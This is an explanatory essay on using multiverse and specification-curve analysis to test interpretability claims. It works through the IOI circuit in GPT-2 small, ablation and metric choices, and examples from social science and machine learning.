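# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis for interpretability claims

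## Analysis choices behind an interpretability result

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results, whereas an ordinary study reports one. According to *IPMAN* (2026), Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 for cases in which researchers can process one set of raw data into many different data sets. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what happens inside a neural network, has a similar problem. Researchers disable parts of a network, measure what changes, and infer what the parts do, and they can do each step in several reasonable ways.

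### One finding in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and revises those lists in each of its 12 layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for a token's list at one layer, while other researchers use it for the output of any internal component. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

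Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task that circuit researchers have replicated most often, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026). The model sees "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small does this. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every such prompt can be solved by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

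Their answer was a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, some steer later heads away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Readers will probably remember the claim that these heads do the task. The claim is based on a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues disabled the heads outside the circuit and measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded the logit of "John". That gap averages 3.56 in the full model. The circuit alone comes within 0.46 of it, which is 87% of the full model's performance.

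Many decisions went into the 87%. Wang and colleagues disabled only heads and left the MLP blocks working. They had found that the model could work without any single MLP block except the first, but failed completely when all the later ones were disabled together, so their result is that these heads do the task given working MLP blocks. They replaced the outputs of the disabled heads with averages instead of deleting them, and took the averages over prompts with three different names, because averages over ordinary IOI prompts would still have carried the information that some name repeats. They computed a separate average for each template to keep the grammatical role of each word position fixed. Each decision has a stated reason, but on most of them another careful researcher could have chosen differently, and might then have published a different percentage or a different list of heads.

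### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment for finding out which component matters is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The researcher first runs a clean prompt, such as the one about John and Mary, and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, for instance the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, except that one head now receives its saved activation from the clean run. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. With LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the usual score is

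$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means patching this one head fully restored the clean behaviour.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction and put corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it in a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Corrupting one of two heads has no effect if the other can do the job alone, and restoring only one has no effect if the job needs both. The first case occurs in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads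 at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. From that experiment alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, when in fact a group of "backup" heads had taken over the copying.

The corrupted prompt is also a choice, since patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the IOI sentence. Replacing the names but keeping the pattern (Alice and Bob, then Alice again) locates the heads that carry the identity of the names. Using three different names removes the repetition, so patching finds the heads that detect it.

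Ablation is the wider term: replacing an internal activation with some other value to see what depends on it. Four replacement values are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt, which makes it the same operation as patching.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the model's representation of key words and uses the activations that result. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the normal spread of those representations.

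Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that these replacement values remove different information. Zeros and noise can push a model far outside its normal range of activity. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. In indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the next word is always a name. Zero ablation therefore finds a circuit that includes the components that make the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation finds only the components that select Mary over John. Both circuits are legitimate, but they are for different tasks, and the claim "these heads do the task" could refer to either.

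### Metrics

The same model can look nearly perfect or mediocre on the same task, depending on the metric. Wang and colleagues found that, over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ somewhat between the two studies, but a spread like this can arise even with identical prompts, because a model can rank "Mary" far above "John" and still put much of its probability on "his" or "the".

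Logit difference is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, partly because it ignores anything that raises both scores equally. It can mislead when a patch damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so damage that flattens the output lowers that answer's score and looks like a recovery. Changes in probability depend on the starting point, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer came first, so it may miss a component with a real but partial effect. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are over every token in the vocabulary. It detects deviations in both directions, including many that have nothing to do with either answer.

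Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics every time. This takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement among the metrics is stronger evidence than any single one. Doing this is a small multiverse analysis that varies the metric and holds the other choices fixed.

### Dictionaries and steering vectors

Not all interpretability claims concern heads. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary: a small network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned list. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out first, training minimises

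$$\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the original activation, *x̂* is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and *z* is the list of feature values. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and the researcher sets the balance with λ. Some of the resulting features have a plain meaning, such as "Arabic text". The AI company Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and could turn it up until a chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

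The researcher also chooses the dictionary's width, which is the number of features it lists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this width is separate from the number of features the model really has, which nobody knows. The width affects what a feature means. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which a small dictionary has one feature for punctuation in general, while a large one has a feature for commas. The claim that a model "has a punctuation feature" may therefore hold for one dictionary but not another, even though the model is the same.

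A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept. Researchers add it to the activations while the model runs to change the model's behaviour. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the most widely used method, in which the researcher collects two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations on each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the common methods and finds that they differ mainly in the number of contrasting examples, the layer and token position where they read the activations, and whether they transform the result further. Researchers rarely know the right layer in advance. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists elsewhere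 in the network.

### The choices in one table

An axis is an analysis choice that a researcher can make in several ways, and each way is a level of that axis. A specification is one complete set of choices, such as mean ablation, logit difference and one prompt template. Just four axes, with four replacement values, three metrics, two kinds of component and two treatments of word position, give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications.

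Miller and colleagues describe an ablation method by six settings, and the seven published circuit studies they compared each used a different combination. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a multiverse analysis of the IOI task, adds choices about the search for the circuit, such as the search algorithm's objective and the cut-off for the circuit's size.

| Axis | Usual levels | What changing the level does |
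|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Layers; heads and MLP blocks; neurons; dictionary features | Sets which parts a claim can name |
| Kind of component | Node (a component's whole output); edge (one connection between two components) | An edge ablation reaches one receiver; a node ablation reaches everything downstream |
| Replacement value | Zero; mean; resample; noise | Removes everything, or only what varies across reference prompts |
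| Corrupted or reference prompts | Names swapped; new names in the same pattern; three different names | Fixes which difference between prompts the experiment can detect |
| Direction and target | Break a clean run or repair a corrupted one; act on the circuit or on everything outside it | Shifts the test between "necessary" and "sufficient" |
| Token positions | All positions; only those the circuit specifies | Makes the hypothesis under test looser or stricter |
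| Metric | Logit difference; probability; accuracy; KL divergence | Rewards different kinds of success and hides different failures |
| Search objective and size cut-off | Several scoring rules; small to large circuits | Ranks connections differently and keeps more or fewer of them |
| Prompt template and sample | Wording; order of the names; random seed | Changes the sentences that the claim rests on |
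| Dictionary | Width; sparsity setting; design | Splits or merges the features available for an explanation |
| Steering recipe | Number of contrasting examples; layer; token position | Can turn a weak effect into a strong one, or the reverse |

### Forking paths and selective reporting

Psychologists and statisticians call the freedom to make such choices researcher degrees of freedom. The obvious way to abuse it is to try many analyses and publish the best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, worried more about honest researchers who run only one analysis. They write such an analysis as *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), where *y* is the data, *φ* the set of analysis choices, and *T* the test. Because *φ* depends on *y*, the same researcher would have made different choices with different data.

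Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans score differently on a math test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher might find the pattern only among men, and could explain that men are more ideological. If the pattern had appeared only among women, the researcher would have explained that women are more sensitive to context.

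Suppose that no real effect exists, and that the researcher notices a larger gap among men and tests the men at the usual 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If the gap had been larger among women, the researcher would have tested the women instead. The researcher ran only one test, but either group could have produced a false alarm, so the true false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With ten independent comparisons to choose from, it would be about 40%. The researcher never feels tempted to pick a favorable test, because in this garden "whatever route you take seems predetermined".

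Analysis choices in interpretability can also depend on the data, even when they look innocent, as in the IOI study. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring mean ablation to zero ablation. The first was that zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation. The second was that zero ablation had produced noisy results in practice, which is a reason that depends on the data. If zero ablation had looked clean and mean ablation noisy, a reasonable researcher could have chosen zero ablation and defended that choice just as well.

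However, the statistical argument applies only partly to interpretability. Gelman and Loken were writing about small samples and weak effects, and they accept that the problem shrinks when effects and samples are large. An interpretability researcher can generate 100,000 prompts in an afternoon, so sampling error is often less of a concern than disagreement between two sound methods, which may persist however many prompts the researcher runs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

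If a paper reports only one specification, readers cannot tell what the others would have produced. This leaves room for selective reporting, in which researchers knowingly or unknowingly publish the analyses that support a claim and omit those that do not. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking favourable tasks or examples among the field's known pitfalls. Cherry-picking sounds deliberate, but a researcher who drops a noisy ablation early and forgets about it leaves readers equally uninformed.

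The proposal is that researchers who make an interpretability claim should list the defensible levels of each axis, run every combination, and publish all the results. They can show these as a specification curve, which plots the results in order above a panel marking the choices behind each one. Whether this protects readers from selective reporting well enough to justify the extra work is an empirical question, and both the experience of social science and the experiments on neural networks are relevant to it.

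## The record in social science and machine learning

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on a 2013 study by Kristina Durante and two colleagues. The researchers had surveyed 275 women, and later another 502, about their menstrual cycles, relationships and religious beliefs, and had also asked the second group about politics. They reported that fertility affects single and committed women in opposite ways. Single women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious than other single women and more likely to vote for Barack Obama, while fertile women in relationships were more religious than other women in relationships and more likely to vote for Mitt Romney.

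To test this, Durante's team had to use questionnaire answers to classify each woman as fertile or not and as single or not. Steegen et al. found five choices in that step. The fertile window could be days 7–14, 6–14, 8–14 or 9–17 of the cycle. Researchers could estimate the start of the next period, which determines the cycle day, in three ways. A woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" could count as single, count as committed, or be excluded. Researchers could also keep or exclude women with irregular cycles and, separately, women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from Durante's other papers, so the original team would probably have accepted them.

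For the second survey, this gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their periods. Removing these left 210 specifications. The first survey lacked one of the ways to estimate the next period, so it had only 120 specifications.

| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications with p below .05 |
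|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | .012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second survey | .004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | .004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | .002 | 57% of 210 |

The first row is the worst for the original paper. Its result was one of only seven significant ones among 120, which readers of the paper could not have known. In the other rows where Durante's team had found an effect, about half of the specifications also show one. Steegen et al. concluded that these data are too weak to establish whether fertility affects politics.

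Steegen et al. also looked at which choices mattered, and this is probably the more useful part of the exercise. The results for social attitudes depended almost entirely on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Almost every specification was significant when these women counted as single, and none was when they counted as committed. The next survey could avoid this ambiguity by asking a clearer question. Had the original surveys done so, the two multiverses would have shrunk to 40 and 70 specifications, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, would have fixed one of the 210 specifications in advance, but the choice would have been just as arbitrary.

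### Specification curves and the joint test

Steegen et al. deliberately offered no overall verdict and no threshold for calling a result robust. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a three-step procedure for reaching a verdict. Their main example was a 2014 paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public finds them less threatening and prepares less.

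The first step is to list the reasonable specifications, which are those that fit the theory, are statistically valid, and do not duplicate one another. The logarithms of *x* + 1 and *x* + 1.1, for example, would be duplicates. *IPMAN* tabulates the hurricane choices as three ways to drop the deadliest storms, four ways to drop the most damaging ones, two measures of femininity, two regression models, two scales for damage, six ways to let the effect depend on a storm's severity, and three ways to control for the year. Combining these choices gives 1,728 specifications. The list still involved judgement. Simonsohn and colleagues could have more than doubled the sample by adding tropical storms, which also have gendered names, but they left them out because most studies cannot expand their data so easily.

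The second step is to run every specification and plot the estimates as a curve. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign that the original paper predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. The journal had already published four critiques, each with its own analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues counted nearly 1,700 analyses that could have supported such a critique and 37 that could have supported a reply defending the paper.

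The third step is a joint test of how unusual the curve would be if names had no effect. Standard formulas don't work here because all the specifications use the same storms, so their results are correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any link between name and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled curves that are at least as extreme as the real one, with exact ties counting half. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so the 37 in the real data are not unusual.

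They ran the same test on a well-known experiment in which economists sent out fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names or other names. The experiment had two findings, each with 90 reasonable specifications.

| Claim | Median effect | Specifications with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
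| Black names get fewer calls from employers | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points smaller gain (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

One claim holds up well, one is doubtful, and the hurricane claim fails. In the middle column, all 90 specifications for the first résumé finding agree on the direction of the effect, but the p-value is .125. Since ties count half, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, which had no effect by construction, must also have produced 90 estimates with the same sign, so agreement among analyses of the same data is much weaker evidence than it looks.

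Shuffling works when any hurricane could have received any name, but in most surveys nobody assigned the variable of interest at random. For those cases, researchers alter the data so that the hypothesis of no effect is true, draw many new samples from the altered data, and compare the curves as before. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, tested this approach on simulated data with no effect, using a regression model whose assumptions the data violated. Individual regressions gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test gave them about 5% of the time, the intended rate. The journal version also changed the summary numbers. According to HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the journal version keeps the median effect and the share of significant results in the predicted direction, and uses the average z-value (an estimate divided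 by its standard error) as the third.

The joint test protects against bad statistical assumptions, but it cannot detect a specification that should not have been included. For that reason, specr, a popular software package for these curves, did not offer the test for a long time. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* says the developers still worry about misuse and added the test only because users kept asking for it.

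### Three uses of a multiverse

Ten years on, Andrew Gelman, one of the original authors, returned to the method with Rohrer and Hullman. Their paper, *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, separates three uses of it, which are critique, persuasion and inference. The fertility study is an example of critique. The aim was to find out what Durante's team might plausibly have reported instead, so it was right to build the list from their own habits. In a blog post about the paper, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman recalls Gelman saying something like "we didn't think people would actually start doing it".

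Using a multiverse to persuade is nearly the opposite, because the researcher starts with a claim to defend and runs the analysis to answer objections in advance. Julia Rohrer and two co-authors did this in 2017 for the question of whether birth order shapes personality. Earlier work had found negligible differences in the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists usually measure, but firstborns and later-borns might still have differed in narrower traits such as risk taking. For almost every trait they examined, the vast majority of specifications gave no significant difference. The curve also showed that a researcher could report almost any birth-order effect by picking one of the few specifications that supported it, which helps to explain why the literature contained so many. Anyone who still believes in a large effect on these traits has to defend a small and unusual group of analyses.

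This worked because the results were nearly unanimous and few readers objected to the list. Neither condition held for screen time. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve of the association between digital technology use and adolescent well-being in three large data sets, and concluded that any association is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the analysis choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data sets, and in 2022 reported a substantial negative association.

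The two conclusions could both be true, because Twenge and colleagues' result is for girls and social media, while Orben and Przybylski covered adolescents and digital technology in general. The two teams disagreed about which analyses address the question that worried parents are asking, and running more regressions could not resolve that. Simonsohn and colleagues had anticipated this kind of disagreement. They thought a specification curve would help when two researchers accept the same list of analyses but have reported different items from it. When the lists differ, they wrote, the remedy is better theory or training.

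A researcher may also leave a multiverse analysis out of the paper if it fails to support the claim. This is selective reporting of whole analyses rather than individual specifications, and it weakens multiverse analysis as a means of persuasion because readers cannot see the omission.

Inference is the most ambitious use, in which the researcher does not know the answer and hopes to learn it from the whole set of results. Rohrer and colleagues are sceptical of this use. How often a result appears depends on how many variants of each choice somebody thought to include, so the most common result is not necessarily the most probable. If a researcher adds five more ways to define an outlier, the share of positive results may change even though the phenomenon under study has not. The alternative is to treat every result as possible, however rare it is. That is defensible only if every specification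 is defensible, and it seldom satisfies authors and readers who want a clear answer.

### Analyses that answer different questions

The most damaging criticism of the method is that it can combine analyses with different estimands, the exact quantities they aim to estimate. Two such analyses can both be correct and still disagree, so the spread between their results does not measure uncertainty about any single quantity.

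The argument first became prominent in a dispute about human analysts. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported on 29 teams that had used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not explain the differences, and the organisers suggested that such variation may be hard to avoid even among honest experts. Many readers took this as bad news for social science.

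Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the project in 2021. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise it, the spread shrinks greatly once one keeps only the analyses that plausibly target the same estimand. Nobody had told the teams whether the question was about all players or about players who are alike in every respect except skin colour. Each version requires different control variables, which could explain why the teams' results diverged. Circuit researchers have the same problem when they use zero ablation and mean ablation and find circuits for two different tasks.

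Rohrer and colleagues add that the drift is itself a finding if the aim is to document how researchers behave. Readers of a published paper usually cannot tell which version of the question its authors chose, or whether they noticed they were making a choice.

A much larger dispute followed in 2025, when Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas computed 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and found that many well-studied effects change in sign as well as significance. Auspurg replied that most of these models should never have been included. Her rules exclude inferior estimators, non-equivalent samples and measures, and models that leave out a confounder or control for something that happens after the cause. In one of the four applications, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications, or one in 80, met these rules. The results became more stable once most of the unjustified models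 were removed.

The two sides were partly arguing about different faults. Auspurg's rules remove models that estimate the intended quantity badly because they use a poor estimator, as well as models with the wrong controls, which may estimate a different quantity well. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Their objection is reasonable, because a researcher who removes 79 of every 80 specifications could easily remove the inconvenient ones. But strict rules do not have to reduce a multiverse to a single analysis, since Auspurg's list of 1,152 is still more than five times as long as the longest in Steegen et al.

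*IPMAN* traces much of this dispute to how people read the results. Some readers treat the distribution of estimates as meaningful in itself and count how many are positive or significant, as Ganslmeier and Vlandas first did. Others read each estimate only together with the choices that produced it. A 2026 review it cites found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses use the first approach. In their reply, Ganslmeier and Vlandas moved towards the second and described their method as a way to learn which decisions matter most.

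### Which choices belong together

In 2021 Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed a way to decide what belongs in one multiverse. They sort analysis choices into three types:

- **Type E, principled equivalence.** The researcher has good reason to think that the options are interchangeable. All of them belong in the multiverse.
- **Type N, principled non-equivalence.** One option is known to be better, or the options answer different questions. They do not belong in the same multiverse.
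- **Type U, uncertainty.** The researcher cannot tell whether the options are equivalent. Each should have its own multiverse, and readers should see them side by side.

Options can fail to be equivalent because one is a less valid measurement, estimates a different effect, or has less statistical power. In the fertility study, days 6 to 14 and days 7 to 14 are plausibly equivalent (type E). A hormone test for ovulation and a calendar estimate would be nonequivalent (type N), since the test is more accurate.

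A researcher who wrongly treats a single three-way choice as arbitrary can fill two thirds of the multiverse with unsuitable analyses, and a second such mistake raises the share to eight ninths because the choices multiply. In a simulated example by Del Giudice and Gangestad, about 99% of the specifications in a mechanically generated multiverse were not equivalent alternatives for the question.

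Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible in theory but hard to apply. Researchers often lack the knowledge needed to sort the choices, so type U will be common, and every type U choice multiplies the number of separate multiverses to write up and read. Without preregistration, a researcher could also decide what counts as equivalent after seeing which decision favours the claim.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) tries to make explicit the hard part of the analysis, which is deciding which variables to control for. For example, an economist estimating the wage premium for union members must decide whether to compare only workers in the same occupation. If occupation influences both who joins a union and how much they earn, it is a confounder, and ignoring it biases the result. If joining a union leads to a better occupation, which then leads to higher pay,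 occupation is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the effect being measured. Data alone do not show which is true, and economists have argued about it for decades.

Okubo asks researchers to draw each serious position as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Established rules then determine which sets of controls are valid under each graph, and software can list them. The researcher runs a separate multiverse for every graph. Let *μ*<sub>g</sub> be the average estimate under graph *g*, *v*<sub>g</sub> the variance of the estimates under that graph, *w*<sub>g</sub> the graph's weight, and *μ̄* the weighted average over all graphs. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

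$$\underbrace{\sum_g w_g v_g}_{W:\ \text{within graphs}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\bar{\mu})^2}_{B:\ \text{between graphs}}$$

The structural share is *B* / (*B* + *W*). Suppose one graph gives estimates of 1.0 and 1.2, and another gives 3.0 and 3.2. The variance within each graph (*W*) is 0.01, the variance between them (*B*) is 1, and the structural share is 99%. The theory behind each graph gives a precise answer, and the open question is which theory is right. Pooling the four estimates would hide this, and the wide spread would make the result look fragile.

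The union data behave somewhat like this. A common measure of robustness divides the average estimate by its total standard error, and researchers conventionally look for a value of at least 2. The pooled union multiverse scores 1.05, with one estimate in five negative. Yet under each of six candidate graphs the premium is positive and significant. (Under a seventh, in which occupation is a confounder before a worker joins and a mediator afterwards, no set of controls in these data can identify the effect.)

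Estimates of a job training programme's effect on earnings ran from about −$8,500 to +$1,700, but the negative ones came from models that ignored what people had earned before the programme. Okubo could find no account of who enters such programmes that justifies leaving out earlier earnings. Among the causal graphs that treat earlier earnings as a confounder, the regression estimates lie near +$1,000. The hurricane effect, by contrast, is weak and rarely significant under every graph, so its critics were right whichever graph one accepts.

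Sampling noise can inflate the structural share. In a simulation where the graphs did not really disagree, its median was still 49%, and it exceeded 93% in one run out of 20. Okubo therefore recommends looking first at the difference between the graphs in the original units, with its margin of error. Researchers must still judge which graphs are worth drawing, though an arrow in a diagram is easier to criticise than the absence of 91,000 regressions.

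### The first machine learning multiverse

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to machine learning. Steegen et al. could list every specification, but many machine learning choices are continuous, such as the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move at each training step. Each specification can also require training a network from scratch.

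They trained networks at a limited number of settings and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried settings along with its own uncertainty. They then chose the next settings to reduce the total uncertainty most. Ordinary tuning concentrates on the best-looking region, so it can miss the overall pattern. In a small demonstration with a tumour classifier, tuning suggested a single region of good settings, while exploration with the same number of runs revealed a long plateau.

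Their first real case was a dispute about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues argued that the popular optimizer Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, offers little advantage over plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which did better in their experiments. Two later groups eliminated SGD's advantage by tuning ε, a tiny constant in Adam's formula that most people leave alone. But finding one setting at which Adam catches up refutes only the claim that SGD always does better, and is little evidence of what usually happens.

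Bell and colleagues repeated one of Wilson's image recognition experiments with different learning rates and values of ε. SGD outperformed Adam across a wide range of learning rates. Adam did better at rates below about 0.001 and perhaps also at the very highest rates, where the predictions were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the performance gap between the optimizers, and ε accounted for almost none.

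This result is clear, but it has an estimand problem of its own. At each point of the search, both optimizers used the same learning rate. Practitioners usually tune each optimizer separately and compare the best versions, and the result does not show which optimizer would win that comparison. Bell and colleagues briefly address this practical question, suggesting that the choice of optimizer may make little difference to the final error if the learning rate is suitable.

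The second case was the claim that networks generalise worse when they process more training examples at each step. Bell and colleagues varied the number of examples per step (the batch size), the learning rate, the type of network and the data set. On two image data sets and for all three types of network, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent generalisation gap for batch sizes up to 8,192.

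The evidence is weaker than for the optimizers. Of 224 training runs, nine failed to converge and 115 missed the required training accuracy, so more than half were excluded from the analysis. On a third data set, no network generalized to new images. In the formal test, the odds in favour of an interaction between batch size and learning rate were less than 2 to 1, or about 3 to 1 without the failed data set. The plots are more convincing. All the experiments together took 1,138 GPU hours and cost roughly $775.

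The practice has spread slowly since then. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs a multiverse analysis on each of three published studies from computational social science, a field that applies computational methods to texts and online data. One of the studies had found that newspapers write more about China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 specifications gave a positive estimate, and most of the intervals excluded zero. Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting the specifications that crash or fail to converge, which researchers usually drop without mention.

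They say multiverse analysis is still rare in their field mainly because of the programming and computing it requires. Every added choice multiplies an already heavy computation. The programming should become less of an obstacle, since Hullman points out that AI agents can already build a multiverse from a published paper. To reduce the computing, Linde and colleagues suggest a "mini-multiverse" of the few most important choices. They add that researchers should preregister it, because deciding which choices are important gives researchers another chance to pick the convenient ones.

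## How to build and read a multiverse for an interpretability claim

Interpretability researchers often report a description, such as "the late layers do this", which they have to turn into something a computer can check before they can count how many specifications support it. Survey researchers can usually skip this step because their result is already a number, such as a regression coefficient, so they can sort their specifications from the smallest estimate to the largest.

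### Writing the claim

Suppose a 12-layer model completes sentences with the correct one of two names, and a researcher thinks its late layers are responsible for this behaviour. To make the claim checkable, the researcher divides the layers into early (1–4), middle (5–8) and late (9–12). A function adds up the effects of ablating the layers in each band and returns the band with the largest total. The claim is true for a specification if the function returns "late". If it returns "early" or "middle", the claim is false for that specification, and the returned band is the rival description it supports.

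Mahale calls such a function a claim map, and fixed one in ordinary code before running the main experiment. Code was a better choice than a language model, which might describe the same circuit differently on two runs and make it impossible to separate variation in the wording from variation in the circuits. The cut-offs inside the function are choices too. Mahale's function sorts circuits by size and layer, so Mahale repeated the calculation with other size cut-offs to see how much they affected the result.

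A vague claim such as "some layers matter more than others" would probably be true in every specification, so the function should check the researcher's claim at the level of detail they intend to publish.

The researcher also has to state the estimand. In the invented case, it could be the average drop in the model's preference for the right name when a layer loses the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. That definition fits mean and resample ablation but not zero ablation, which also removes the information all the prompts share.

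### Listing and sorting the choices

Next, the researcher lists the axes and gives a reason for each level. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, calls an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. Researchers can look for such analyses in the published literature, ask a panel of experts, or ask independent teams for one preferred analysis each. All of these methods involve judgement, and the literature over-represents analyses that were easy to publish. Mahale took every level from a published implementation. This makes the list hard to rig, but it also left out optimal ablation, a defensible method, because the software library did not include it.

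Researchers can also set a minimum standard and drop any specification that fails it, such as an ablation that leaves the model producing gibberish. Effect size is a bad standard because, as Short and colleagues warn, a larger effect may come from a biased measurement. A researcher who keeps the specifications with the clearest effects is also again choosing specifications by their results.

Two defensible analyses may answer different questions. Short and colleagues give the example of a behavioural task that one psychologist scores by the proportion of correct answers and another by d′, which corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both scores are standard, but they measure different things. To check whether two levels belong in the same multiverse, an analyst can imagine that they give different answers and ask whether one of the answers would have to be wrong. That would be true of two random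 samples of the same prompts, but the answers from zero and mean ablation could both be right, so those two methods belong in separate multiverses.

Metrics fall in between. Logit difference and probability can give different effect sizes and both be correct, but the invented claim concerns only which band has the largest effect, and a researcher could reasonably expect the two metrics to agree on that. The claim and the estimand have to come first because whether two levels are interchangeable depends on what the researcher wants to know. Cases that stay doubtful are the uncertain type in Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, and readers should see them side by side.

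Short and colleagues treat this sorting as optional. A critique of a published study can keep analyses with other estimands, but a test of one claim should leave them out.

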